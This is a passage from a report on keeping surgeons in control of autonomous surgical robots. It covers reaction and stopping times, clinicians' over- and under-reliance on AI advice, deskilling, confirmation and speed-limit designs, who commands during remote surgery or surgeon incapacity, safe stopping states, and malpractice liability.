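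*Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022) reports a measured noticing time, though not from surgery. The researchers filmed five people's faces as a robot made mistakes. On average, their expressions changed 0.02 seconds before the error visibly began, because people could see some errors coming. But the standard deviation was 2.21 seconds, so some reactions came much later. The table uses these times in the formula and keeps the other figures, which are invented, unchanged unless stated.

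| Case | Total time | Distance at 5 mm per second | Top speed for a 2 mm margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented times | 1.2 s | 6 mm | 1.7 mm per second |
| Average noticing time in the robot study, about zero | 0.6 s | 3 mm | 3.3 mm per second |
| Noticing one standard deviation later than that average | 2.8 s | 14 mm | 0.7 mm per second |
| Robot takes two seconds to halt because it finishes a planned burst of movement | 3.0 s | 15 mm | 0.7 mm per second |
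| Remote link delays the picture and the stop command by 0.1 s each | 1.4 s | 7 mm | 1.4 mm per second |

The time a surgeon takes to notice an error is the largest uncertainty here, and a better stop button does not shorten it. Surgeons may well notice later than the people in the robot study did, because a robot pushing the wrong bin looks wrong, whereas a clip applier moving smoothly towards the common bile duct looks much like one moving towards the cystic duct. A manufacturer should therefore calculate its speed limits from slow responses, since limits based on the average response would leave many patients unprotected.

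Some movements finish too quickly for a surgeon to interrupt with a stop button. If a clip applier's jaws are 8 mm apart and close at 10 mm per second, they meet in 0.8 seconds, before a surgeon who needs a total of 1.2 seconds can stop them. In that case, protection has to come before the jaws start to move.

Software can also detect errors. *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2020) describes a monitor that recognises the gesture a surgical robot is making and checks whether it looks unsafe. Its average reaction-time window was 1,693 milliseconds for moving blocks, a training exercise, and 57 milliseconds for suturing. At 5 mm per second, a tool moves about 8.5 mm in the longer window and 0.3 mm in the shorter. The monitor's F1 score, which penalises missed errors and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.88 for the blocks and 0.76 for suturing.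 However, it only looks for errors that show up in the robot's movement, so it would probably miss a clip placed neatly on the wrong duct.

Detecting the surgeon's alarm from their facial expression would be even slower. The program in *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* detected errors an average of 5.98 seconds late. In that time, a tool moving at 5 mm per second would travel about 30 mm.

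### When clinicians accept wrong advice

The calculation assumes that the surgeon will disagree with the robot. Experiments in which clinicians received wrong advice suggest that many would not, but nearly all of these experiments were done outside surgery.

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among the moderately experienced, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced.

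The experiment used no real AI, and a product that was wrong three times in ten would probably not stay in use for long, so the figures are a poor guide to how often bias harms patients. But the set-up does resemble an operation, because a surgeon who has watched a robot place several clips correctly has the same kind of reason to trust it when it reaches for the wrong duct.

Training does not reliably prevent the problem. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Those randomly assigned to receive suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received correct ones.

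Hospitals also can't rely on how much people say they trust a machine to predict whether they will override its errors. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study of mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them.

An experiment closer to the operating room had a more encouraging result. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other senior clinicians from six health systems 12 simulated cases of injured children. The clinicians had to decide under a time limit whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They were more likely to be right with an AI summary and recommendation than with no AI, even though the recommendations were occasionally wrong. The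 summary alone gave no significant improvement over no AI, and neither version slowed the clinicians down.

Wrong advice may have done less damage here because it was only occasional and because the recommendation appeared at the end of each case, where it served as a check on views many participants had already formed. The experiment is good evidence that advice can help under time pressure, but the participants were answering questions online, and none of them had to stop a machine that was already acting on its own advice.

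Researchers have warned about this bias in surgery but have seldom measured it. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a SAGES white paper, predicts that some surgeons will passively accept an incorrect recommendation. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* adds that the bias can also lead surgeons to do nothing because the system has raised no alert. In the gallbladder example, a surgeon might take the lack of an alert as confirmation that the tube is the right one.

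### When clinicians reject correct advice

Clinicians can also err by trusting the machine too little. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 223 dermatologists classified images of skin lesions as benign or malignant and then saw an AI's answer. In the 1,384 cases where the dermatologist was initially wrong and the AI was right, the dermatologist switched to the correct answer only 139 times, or 10%. In the 569 cases where the dermatologist was initially right and the AI was wrong, the dermatologist kept the correct answer 86% of the time. The AI raised the dermatologists' accuracy by about one percentage point on average. More experienced dermatologists relied on it less.

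The dermatologists differed greatly from the radiologists, perhaps partly because they had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. A surgeon who has just commanded a clip has also committed, so the findings on dermatologists may be the better guide when a robot blocks the movement, while those on radiologists may be more useful when the robot proposes the clip.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports 499 image assessments in which the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. Clinicians rejected the AI's advice in 104 of them. Their final diagnosis was right only 32% of the time when they rejected the advice and 96% of the time when they accepted it. Accepting the advice worked this well because the AI was very accurate on the test images. Accepting advice as readily from a weaker system, or for patients unlike those in the AI's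 training data, would do harm.

Experts seem especially prone to rejecting help. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a condition of the gullet, found that examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases, and that experienced examiners were particularly reluctant to trust them. Experts also stayed more confident than non-experts whether or not the AI was right. These findings support asking for new evidence before a surgeon releases a block on a hard-to-reverse step.

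### What happens to skill

An override is of little use if the surgeon who takes over can no longer do the step well. The best-known evidence on loss of skill concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths such as adenomas, which can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight growths on the screen. The study compared examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the centres introduced it and 648 from the three months after. The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

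That is a relative fall of about a fifth, among doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study was observational, and the patients in the later period were somewhat younger, which would by itself lower the detection rate. The fall remained significant after adjusting for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away, and counted the examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

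| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was the rise among inexperienced doctors while they had the AI, and it was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Some of those doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

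The two studies are compatible, because the Polish doctors were working with AI on some days and without it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade after the AI has gone. Surgery is closer to the Polish arrangement, which is the more worrying case, because a surgeon who has to take over from a robot is still using one. However, neither study tested hand movements, and spotting a growth on a screen is more like recognising the cystic duct than sewing up a torn one.

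### Watching and taking over from a console

Some of the evidence on lost awareness comes from surgery, though from robots that the surgeon moves by hand. *Robotic Surgery from a Gynaecological Oncology Perspective* reports a survey of 152 gynaecological cancer clinicians from 35 countries, in which 32% agreed that robotic surgery had harmed awareness during operations compared with ordinary keyhole surgery. Those with more years of robotic experience were less likely to agree. The survey recorded opinions and did not measure what surgeons had missed.

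The likely causes are physical. According to *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a console surgeon typically sits 2 to 5 metres from the patient with a restricted field of view, and may be slow to recognise the anaesthetist's signals that the patient is getting worse. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* describes surgeons who become absorbed in the console and block out the room, which makes the robot's arms collide. It also describes how bedside assistants have less to do because the surgeon controls more of the instruments, and can lose interest even though they are best placed to see what the surgeon cannot.

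If awareness suffers when the surgeon makes every movement, it may suffer more when the surgeon only watches. The timing of the robot's help could add to the difficulty. *An adaptive human robotic interaction architecture* describes a suction tool that works semi-autonomously when physiological signals show that the surgeon is under heavy mental load. Ten participants took part in developing the detector, and nine new surgical trainees tried the tool. Such help comes when the surgeon most needs it but has the least attention to spare for checking what the tool does.

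There is very little direct evidence on surgeons taking over from a robot halfway through a step. The surgeon in Yee and colleagues' study had to finish one rabbit's operation by hand, but had only just handed over control and still remembered the anatomy clearly. Taking over after ten minutes of watching, with a vessel half sealed, would be much harder.

### A pedal the surgeon must hold down

One remedy is to let the robot move only while the surgeon presses a pedal. Lifting a foot that is already on the pedal may be quicker than finding a button. If this cut the reaction time in the invented example from 0.4 to 0.2 seconds, the tool would travel 5 mm instead of 6. The pedal also ensures that someone is at the controls while the robot moves.

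Holding down a pedal does not ensure that the surgeon is paying attention. A surgeon can keep a foot on it for half an hour while thinking about something else, so the pedal does not shorten the time it takes to notice a problem. It also keeps the surgeon in one place and tires the leg, and a slip of the foot causes a needless stop. A console surgeon already has pedals for the camera and for electrosurgery, so another one adds a chance of pressing the wrong one.

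A startled person may press harder instead of letting go, so many hand-held controls for industrial robots have a three-position switch that stops the machine if the operator either releases the switch or squeezes it too hard. A surgical pedal could work the same way. Releasing the pedal should put the robot in its safe state instead of just cutting the power.

### Preview and confirmation

A robot can instead show the surgeon what it intends to do, for example by drawing the planned clip on the image, and wait for approval. The robot does not move while it waits, so the stopping distance is zero. Of these remedies, only this one works when the jaws close faster than anyone can react.

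The burden on the surgeon depends on how often the robot requests approval. The gallbladder phase that SRT-H performed has 17 steps, and at five seconds for each approval the operation would take about a minute and a half longer. But SRT-H's upper layer also issues a new instruction every three seconds, and no surgeon could think about 20 approvals a minute. Designers should require confirmation only before steps that are hard to reverse.

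Even then, the surgeon may approve a wrong clip for the same reason that the radiologists accepted wrong ratings. The surgeon could be required to mark the cystic duct on the screen before the robot shows its own label. In the studies that Mastrianni and colleagues review, people who had to decide first accepted less of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong, and found such systems less useful. They also cite an experiment in which people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when the AI's recommendation came first. The participants were not experts in the task, but it still seems sensible to have the surgeon mark the duct first when the patient is stable and to show the robot's proposal at once during a bleed.

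### Speed limits near critical structures

The stopping formula gives a speed limit equal to the margin divided by the total time. The margin has to allow for errors in the robot's estimate of position. If the duct appears 2 mm away on the screen but could be 1 mm closer, the usable margin is 1 mm, and the limit in the invented example falls from 1.7 to 0.8 mm per second.

Slowing down for a single clip adds a few seconds, but slowing down for a dissection can add minutes. If clearing the tissue around the ducts takes 600 mm of tool movement, the work lasts two minutes at 5 mm per second and about six minutes at 1.7 mm per second. The slower speed may be worth the delay in a routine operation but not when the patient is bleeding, so the surgeon needs a way to lift the speed limit.

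The main weakness of speed limits is that the robot has to identify the structure it should slow down for. A robot that mistakes the common bile duct for the cystic duct will slow down beside the wrong duct or treat the common bile duct as its target. Speed limits protect against slips and drifting movements much better than against misread anatomy. Very slow movement might also be harder to notice and dull to watch, so the surgeon would take longer to notice a problem, which would offset some of the benefit. A manufacturer should measure the noticing time at both the slow and fast speeds.

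### Stated confidence

If the robot displays its confidence level, the surgeon can check more carefully when that level is low. *Engaging with AI* (2025), an experiment outside surgery, found that people who could see an AI's confidence followed its advice more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Questions from the AI also helped, but showing its past performance tended to make people rely on it more even when it was wrong. A screen showing the robot's last thousand successful clip placements could therefore make the surgeon more likely to accept its mistakes.

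*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians that supports the same conclusion. The physicians worked through six cases with advice available from ChatGPT-5.1, and in three cases the advice contained serious errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, together with a rating and a traffic light for each answer. The ratings came from three language models other than ChatGPT-5.1. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the group received all this information together, the trial cannot show which part helped.

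*Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of software that identifies the ducts during gallbladder removal, advises against any "green-light language" that implies permission to cut. A display could use amber and red but no green. The review also recommends distinguishing structures the camera can see from those the software has inferred, and letting the surgeon hide the overlay and record a disagreement. It recommends a brief prompt at the moment of decision over colours that constantly cover the field, and warns that an alert may come too late if the dangerous movement has already begun.

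*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* points out that a probability with two decimal places may also mislead by looking more certain than the data justify.

### Practice in operating by hand

Hospitals can keep surgeons able to take over by having them do some operations, or some steps, without the robot's help. If the robot is better at a step, the patients in those operations get slightly worse treatment, so surgeons should do part of this practice in simulators and on models. Hospitals also need to make time for it.

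The Polish study suggests that practice alone may not be enough. Its doctors regularly did colonoscopies without AI, yet their detection rate in those examinations fell. A hospital could likewise meet a quota of manual operations without noticing that its surgeons were getting worse. Measuring how well surgeons do a step with the guidance off would be better, and *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* calls this the critical test for trainees.

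Trainees are the harder case because they may never have learned to do the step by hand. A trainee who is prompted at every stage can complete an operation without gaining a lasting understanding of the anatomy or of what to do when something fails. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* predicts that AI will lead to fewer specialists and more generalists in surgery. If so, hospitals may one day have surgeons who have full authority to override a robot but lack the experience to know when they should.

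### A rehearsed handover

Taking over from a robot takes longer than stopping it. While the robot works by itself, its instruments move but the surgeon's hand controls do not. Connecting the controls to the instruments without first aligning them could make an instrument jump or a jaw open. The surgeon also has to find out what each instrument is holding. Until the surgeon is ready, the robot should stay in its safe state.

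A team can shorten the handover by agreeing on the steps beforehand. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* recommends a briefing before every case that covers what to do if an instrument fails and how to convert to open surgery in an emergency. It also recommends training in closed-loop communication, in which the listener repeats an instruction back to confirm it. In a handover done this way, the robot would announce that it had stopped and what it was holding, the bedside assistant would check this by eye and say it aloud, and the surgeon would repeat it before taking the controls. This would give assistants a job during the autonomous steps, which might help them stay interested. Surgeons who have worked as bedside assistants understand that job better, according to *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*.

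Rehearsal takes up time in the operating room or simulator, and the benefit fades as staff change. During the spoken check, the assistant can also slip into reading the robot's announcement back from the screen without looking at the instruments. Instructors can catch this by sometimes making the announcement wrong. They should also vary when the robot fails, so that the team practises taking over during a step, such as with a clamp on a bleeding vessel, as well as between steps.

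## Settling who commands when several people are involved or the surgeon cannot act

A rule that gives final authority to "the surgeon" has to specify which surgeon. A trainee may sit at the console while a senior colleague watches, or the surgeon at the controls may be in another city while a second surgeon stands beside the patient. The only surgeon may also collapse, so someone else must have the authority to decide if the robot then stops and prompts for a decision.

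### Who may call a halt in an ordinary operating room

The lead surgeon decides what to cut and when. An assistant holds tissue aside at the surgeon's direction, a scrub nurse passes instruments, and a circulating nurse fetches supplies and keeps records. The anaesthetist manages the patient's breathing, blood pressure and drugs. According to *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, ultimate responsibility for the patient's safety lies with the surgeon or, in some situations, the anaesthetist.

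Keyhole surgeons inflate the abdomen with gas to make room, which can slow the heart or lower the blood pressure, and the anaesthetist may want the gas out at once. Releasing it makes the abdominal wall sink and the camera lose its view, so a robot working by itself must stop first. A clause should let the anaesthetist halt the robot without the surgeon's agreement, because the anaesthetist can better judge whether the patient will tolerate more surgery.

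Nurses can also hold up an operation. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has the team pause before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. One person, often the circulating nurse, runs the checklist and, under WHO's implementation manual, should hold the team back until it has dealt with every item. Under a similar protocol from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, the team may not start until it has resolved everyone's concerns. Both apply at fixed pauses and give nobody express authority to interrupt a cut.

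For a robot working by itself, the simplest rule is that anyone in the room may stop it but only the surgeon in command may restart it. A bedside assistant may see two arms about to collide when the console surgeon can't. A mistaken stop delays the operation by a minute or so if the robot goes to the right safe state, but it could cause a bleed if the button merely cuts the power and a clamp opens.

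The team should use the briefing before the operation to name the surgeon in command. Otherwise a trainee at one console and a supervisor at another could each assume that the other will respond to the robot. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* warns that AI may make this worse, because decisions from a model can leave people unsure who is in charge. The robot should therefore send its warnings to everyone but its requests for a decision to one named person.

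### Two surgeons and an engineer

On 25 October 2026, Vipul Patel removed the prostate of a patient in Florida by operating the Toumai robot from a console about 56 kilometres away, under an FDA research exemption. A full team stayed with the patient, according to El Mostrador's *Telecirugía* (2026). The operation went well, so nobody had to take over. Libnanews' *Téléchirurgie* reports the same of a March 2026 operation in which a surgeon in London operated on a patient in Gibraltar. The public announcements do not describe the plan for a lost connection.

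The Japan Surgical Society has the most detailed rules. Its *Clinical practice guidelines for telesurgery, 2nd Edition* (Mori, Hirano and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three arrangements. In telementoring, the distant surgeon only advises. In telesurgical support, two surgeons pass control of the robot back and forth. In full telesurgery, which Japan does not allow, there is no surgeon beside the patient. In the first two, the local surgeon has primary responsibility and handles emergencies. If the operation can no longer continue safely, the local surgeon or local staff must promptly decide whether to suspend or end the remote part.

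The remote surgeon can therefore control the instruments without having final authority. The console must be able to switch control between the two surgeons and record each switch, which would settle later arguments about who was operating. However, the guidelines let the remote surgeon take the lead "when necessary" and don't specify who prevails if the two disagree about whether that is necessary.

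The local surgeon may also have little experience of the operation. Japan requires the surgeon to be certified in the specialty and in robotic surgery, but the surgeon need only have done the planned procedure before or had a certified instructor's direct guidance on it once. The hospital must be able to finish the operation by keyhole or open surgery.

An international group reached similar conclusions at a conference in November 2025. *Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery* (Fong, Raptis and colleagues, 2026) lists 21 recommendations from the Clinical Robotic Surgery Association. A local surgeon able to do the operation or control bleeding should be in the operating room for the critical parts of a high-risk procedure, and elsewhere on site for the others. The briefing should name the main decision-maker for each type of emergency. This is more useful than naming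 a single deputy, because different people should take charge of a robot failure and a cardiac emergency.

The panel strongly recommended having a local surgeon, with 92% in favour, although it rated the evidence as low in quality. Several authors work for, or hold stock options in, companies that develop remote surgery. They had a commercial reason to prefer weaker requirements, which makes their support for this costly safeguard somewhat more credible.

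The risk categories need more work. Fong and colleagues define high risk as a chance above 1.5% of major bleeding that requires a transfusion, and they discuss gallbladder removal as a low-risk operation. Yet one study they list, of 233,945 robotic gallbladder removals, reported a transfusion rate of 2.0%. That rate makes the operation high risk under their definition, so the surgeon who could stop the bleeding would have to be in the room. If a hospital followed their discussion instead, that surgeon could be in an office down the corridor.

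China's device regulator has approved a system for remote surgery, and Chinese surgeons have done many of the published cases. In their Chinese-language review, *远程机器人手术的现状、风险特征与安全实施框架*, Sun, Cai and Ji (2026) describe broad agreement that the bedside team should take over quickly when a serious complication needs immediate treatment. The remote surgeon can keep advising but must not delay the bedside team by continuing to operate. Sun, Cai and Ji warn that an unclear chain of command makes an emergency more dangerous, and recommend agreeing on the conditions for a takeover beforehand.

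India's device regulator approved the SSi Mantra robot for telesurgery in 2024, but the national telemedicine guidelines of 2020 expressly exclude remote surgery and so contain no rule on who takes over. According to El Mostrador, Chile's 2023 telemedicine law was written for consultations and does not cover a connection lost during surgery.

Requiring a capable local surgeon seems to remove much of the reason for operating remotely. ERUS (2025), the robotic section of Europe's urology association, reports that surgeons at its meeting raised the ethics of keeping a fully trained robotic surgeon as a local back-up. Fong and colleagues' wording could avoid this problem, because a surgeon who can control bleeding need not be able to perform the whole robotic operation. A general surgeon in a small hospital might open the abdomen, stop the bleeding and arrange a transfer. The patient would survive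 but might still need the original operation. Sun and colleagues add that local surgeons may lose chances to practise if a distant expert always does the key steps, which would gradually make them less able to serve as back-up.

The engineer has a narrower role. Japan requires clinical engineers at both sites and a way to reach the robot's manufacturer in an emergency. *Expert Consensus‐Based Technical Guidelines for Remote Robotic‐Assisted Surgery and Procedures* (Wang, Buehler and colleagues, 2025) includes clinical engineers in the team at the patient's side but does not cover clinical staffing or autonomous robots. The clause should let engineers stop the robot and advise on whether it is fit to restart, but leave the choice of the next movement to a surgeon, because an engineer can know that a motor is overheating without knowing what the instrument is holding. It should also bar the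 manufacturer from changing settings over a maintenance connection during an operation unless the surgeon in command agrees.

### Deciding when the remote surgeon has lost control

A connection usually gets worse before it fails, so the rule needs a threshold for taking control away from the remote surgeon. Japan limits the delay added by the network and image processing to 100 milliseconds. Fong and colleagues want the total delay to be under 300 milliseconds, and ideally under 200. Wang and colleagues measure the total delay from when the surgeon's hand moves to when the surgeon sees the instrument move. A clause that copied one of these numbers without defining the delay could be much stricter or looser than its drafter intended.

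Delays in testing can be far shorter than these limits. *Implementation and preliminary clinical application of a robotic thoracic telesurgery program* describes a chest-surgery programme in a middle-income country. Before the programme's first two operations, 28 robotic surgeons did practice tasks with a delay of 12.0 milliseconds over a wired connection and 32.4 over private 5G. However, Sun and colleagues point out that brief peaks in delay are often more dangerous than a high average. A two-second freeze barely changes the average over ten minutes, but it could come just as the clip closes. The threshold should therefore apply to the longest recent delay.

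Lost connections have caused few reported problems so far. In the human studies that Fong and colleagues list, only two operations were recorded as converted to another method, both in a 2003 series. One patient had a severe heart-rhythm disturbance, and in the other, scar tissue prevented the surgeon from isolating the kidney. A later randomised trial of 72 patients had no conversions. The numbers are small and the surgeons were experts, but the results suggest that teams should rehearse for medical emergencies at least as often as for network failures.

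### A surgeon who collapses or does not answer

During teleoperation, an incapacitated surgeon usually stops moving the instruments, and the da Vinci console also locks them when the surgeon's head leaves the viewer. But a robot performing a step autonomously would continue, and the sensor might still register a surgeon slumped against the viewer as present. The robot must therefore require a deliberate signal from the surgeon at intervals and enter its safe state if none comes.

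Confusion in a surgeon is harder to detect than collapse. Airlines teach pilots to suspect incapacitation if a colleague fails to respond properly to a second challenge, and a surgical team could use the same test. If the surgeon answers but makes no sense, the anaesthetist and one other member of the team could together declare the surgeon unable to command. Requiring two people makes it harder to misuse this power to win an argument about technique.

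A robot may also request a decision and get no reply. The surgeon could be unconscious, or could be deliberately ignoring the screen while dealing with a bleed. Because the robot can't reliably distinguish between these cases, silence should never count as approval. Ficuciello and colleagues' milder form of autonomy, in which a plan starts unless the surgeon vetoes it, would therefore be unsuitable whenever the surgeon might not be paying attention.

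### Why "stop" is not one action

Once nobody is in command, staying still is only sometimes the best choice for a robot that is holding something. The table gives examples that a manufacturer would need to confirm by testing.

| What the robot is doing | First response | When that response becomes dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping a bleeding artery | Keep the jaws closed | If the clamp is on the wrong vessel |
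| Clamping the artery to a kidney so that a surgeon can remove a tumour | Keep the jaws closed and start a timer | After roughly half an hour, as the kidney starts to suffer damage from lack of blood |
| Pulling the gallbladder or bowel aside | Stop pulling and hold gently | If the patient moves, or staff need to start chest compressions |
| Cutting with an electrosurgical hook | Switch off the current, then back away along the path just taken | If the hook has caught tissue, which it could tear |
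| Milling bone | Stop the cutter, then hold still | If staff need to reach the patient quickly |

In the kidney example, holding is safe only for a limited time, so the surgeon who takes over needs to know how long the clamp has been closed. The robot should display that time both at the bedside and at the remote console.

If the patient's heart stops, staff must be able to release any tissue the robot is holding and detach the robot before chest compressions push the body against fixed instruments. A robot that released everything automatically could let go of an artery, so it should open only the grips that the manufacturer has classed as safe to release and leave the rest for a person to open. Each jaw needs a manual release that works without power. Fong and colleagues recommend that both teams rehearse detaching the robot in an emergency.

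Withdrawing an instrument can do harm, even though it looks cautious. If the jaws are closed on tissue, the instrument would pull the tissue with it, and if the camera image is lost, it might hit something on the way out. When the robot can no longer detect what it is holding, it should switch off any cutting or heating, keep its jaws as they are and stop moving.

### An order of succession

The order below is a proposal for a remote operation. Hospitals should test its time limits in simulation, because no published study establishes them.

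| Time since the surgeon in command was lost | Who has authority | What that person may do |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 seconds | Nobody new; the robot stays in its safe state and alerts both sites | Anyone may stop a movement, and a surgeon at the bedside may take over at once in an emergency |
| From 10 seconds | The surgeon at the bedside, after saying so aloud | Anything, including open surgery |
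| From 10 seconds, with no surgeon in the room | The anaesthetist, or another doctor named at the briefing | Control bleeding, release tissue and keep the patient stable, but not continue the operation |
| Within 5 minutes | The surgeon on call in the building | Finish, close, or wait for the connection |
| After 5 minutes, with no surgeon available | The anaesthetist or named doctor | Start the agreed transfer to another hospital |

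In a local operation, the assistant is next in command if qualified to do the procedure, followed by the surgeon on call. The robot is not in the order of command, however well it performs, because no one has given it authority to choose the next step.

Five minutes is too long to wait during a large bleed. At 500 millilitres a minute, a patient would lose 2.5 litres, about half of an adult's blood. At 50 millilitres a minute, the loss would be 250 millilitres, which most adults tolerate. The second surgeon's distance from the table should therefore depend on the rate of the worst likely bleed as well as how often bleeding occurs.

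When the connection to a remote surgeon is restored, the bedside surgeon should keep authority until both have confirmed a handover. The situation may have changed during the outage, and the bedside surgeon's hands may already be inside the patient. The robot should also discard any commands that the network delivers late. Otherwise, a command to close a clip could take effect half a minute after the surgeon sent it.

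### Whether the robot may finish a dangerous step

Some actions do more harm if stopped partway than if finished or never started. A surgical stapler closes tissue with rows of staples and cuts between them, so stopping partway can leave a partly cut bowel clamped in its jaws. If the surgeon is cut off when the last second of work is already planned, finishing may well be less harmful. Sun and colleagues suggest that limited autonomy could be used more widely, to keep the work steady through short interruptions by predicting the surgeon's movements. They would still leave final control with the surgeon, but a remote surgeon cannot exercise it during an outage, so in practice it would depend on the stop button at the bedside.

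The strongest objection to letting the robot finish its current step is that the surgeon may have been trying to stop it when the connection failed. If the surgeon had just noticed that the stapler was on the wrong piece of bowel, and the order to stop never arrived, the robot would complete the mistake. Manufacturers could also define a "step" too broadly. Finishing one stitch takes seconds, but finishing a row of stitches could take ten minutes with nobody in command.

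The threshold for finishing a step is nevertheless lower than for starting it, because some of the damage from a mistake has already happened and stopping now would also do harm. In the earlier example, cutting a disputed duct made sense only if the robot was about 99% likely to be right. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a step is half done, that finishing it on the wrong structure adds 40 units of harm, and that abandoning it on the right structure adds 20. By the same formula, finishing is better if the chance of being right exceeds 40 ÷ (40 + 20), or about 67%.

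A drafter could therefore allow completion, but only under these conditions:

- A surgeon approved that particular action before losing command.
- The part that is dangerous to interrupt has already begun. A robot whose jaws are still open must not close them.
- The action ends within a few seconds, and the robot does not go on to the next one. After closing a clip, it must not cut.
- Tests show that finishing does less harm than stopping, including when the robot has the wrong structure.
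- Anyone at the bedside can still stop it.

The last condition will sometimes produce a worse result, since a frightened assistant may interrupt a staple line that was going well. It is still the better rule for now, because the people at the bedside may see a mistake that neither the robot nor the absent surgeon can.

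## Assigning responsibility for the outcome

An assistant who stops a robot halfway through a staple line may save the patient's bowel or damage it. If the patient is harmed, someone has to explain what happened, someone may have to pay, and occasionally someone may face prosecution. In *Legal, regulatory, and ethical frameworks for development of standards in artificial intelligence*, O'Sullivan, Nevejans and colleagues (2019) call these accountability, liability and culpability, respectively.

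Accountability, in the narrow sense, is a system's capacity to explain its actions. A robot can provide part of this by recording its inputs, internal state and outputs, much as a flight recorder does. The recording would show whether the surgeon pressed stop before or after the robot's jaws closed. It might not show why a learned system chose a particular duct, because a complete record of a neural network can be as hard to interpret as the network itself. A robot cannot be liable under present law, so the cost falls on a person or an organisation, or stays with the patient. It also cannot be culpable, because a crime requires intention or a failure to take care.

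Rising autonomy makes it harder to say whose mistake caused an injury. Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation*, describe the surgeon's work as moving from performing the operation to overseeing it. People still position the patient, configure the robot and choose its strategy, so a robot can cut in the wrong place because someone set it up badly. They cite FDA reports from 2000 to 2013 in which nearly 62% of injuries involved device malfunctions and about 7% of problems were operator errors. But they also cite a figure attributing nearly 43% of equipment failures in surgery to incorrect configuration or settings. The hospital, rather than the manufacturer, may therefore be responsible for some apparent device malfunctions.

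### Negligence and the standard of care

A patient who sues a doctor in the United States or Germany must generally prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the injury, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. A bad result is not enough, so a patient may have no negligence claim if the surgeon takes a dye X-ray, reads it as a competent colleague would and still clips the common bile duct.

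Courts used to judge a doctor's care mainly by what other doctors customarily did. Many now ask what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances. An American jury usually chooses between experts hired by the two sides, while a German court normally appoints an independent expert, whose opinion often decides the case.

Surgeons have no settled custom for overriding an autonomous robot, so lawyers would probably turn to a guideline on the subject. If the guideline required new evidence before releasing a block, a surgeon who skipped that step would have to explain why. Following the guideline would help the surgeon's defence, but neither following it nor departing from it would normally settle the case. Drafters should avoid duties that nobody could perform in the time available, because a court may later hold a surgeon to them.

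*In the Hands of a Robot*, a review of the law on robotic surgery, reports that courts have mostly treated robots as tools and expected surgeons to check the robots' planned actions. That approach works for a da Vinci but works badly for a robot that closes a clip faster than anyone can react. A surgeon who had no chance to stop the clip was probably not negligent for failing to do so, but the patient's lawyer could argue that the surgeon's mistake was switching on the autonomous function in inflamed tissue.

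Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues note that surgeons may also be liable if they did not tell patients beforehand about the risks of using the robot or withheld information about their own skill with it.

### The surgeon as captain of the ship

For part of the twentieth century, some American courts held surgeons liable for the mistakes of nearly everyone in the operating room. The name for this rule, "captain of the ship", comes from *McConnell v. Williams*, a 1949 Pennsylvania Supreme Court case. A hospital intern had put silver nitrate into a newborn's eyes, blinding the baby in one eye. The court held that a jury could find the obstetrician liable for the intern's negligence, and compared a surgeon's control of the operating room to a captain's control of a ship.

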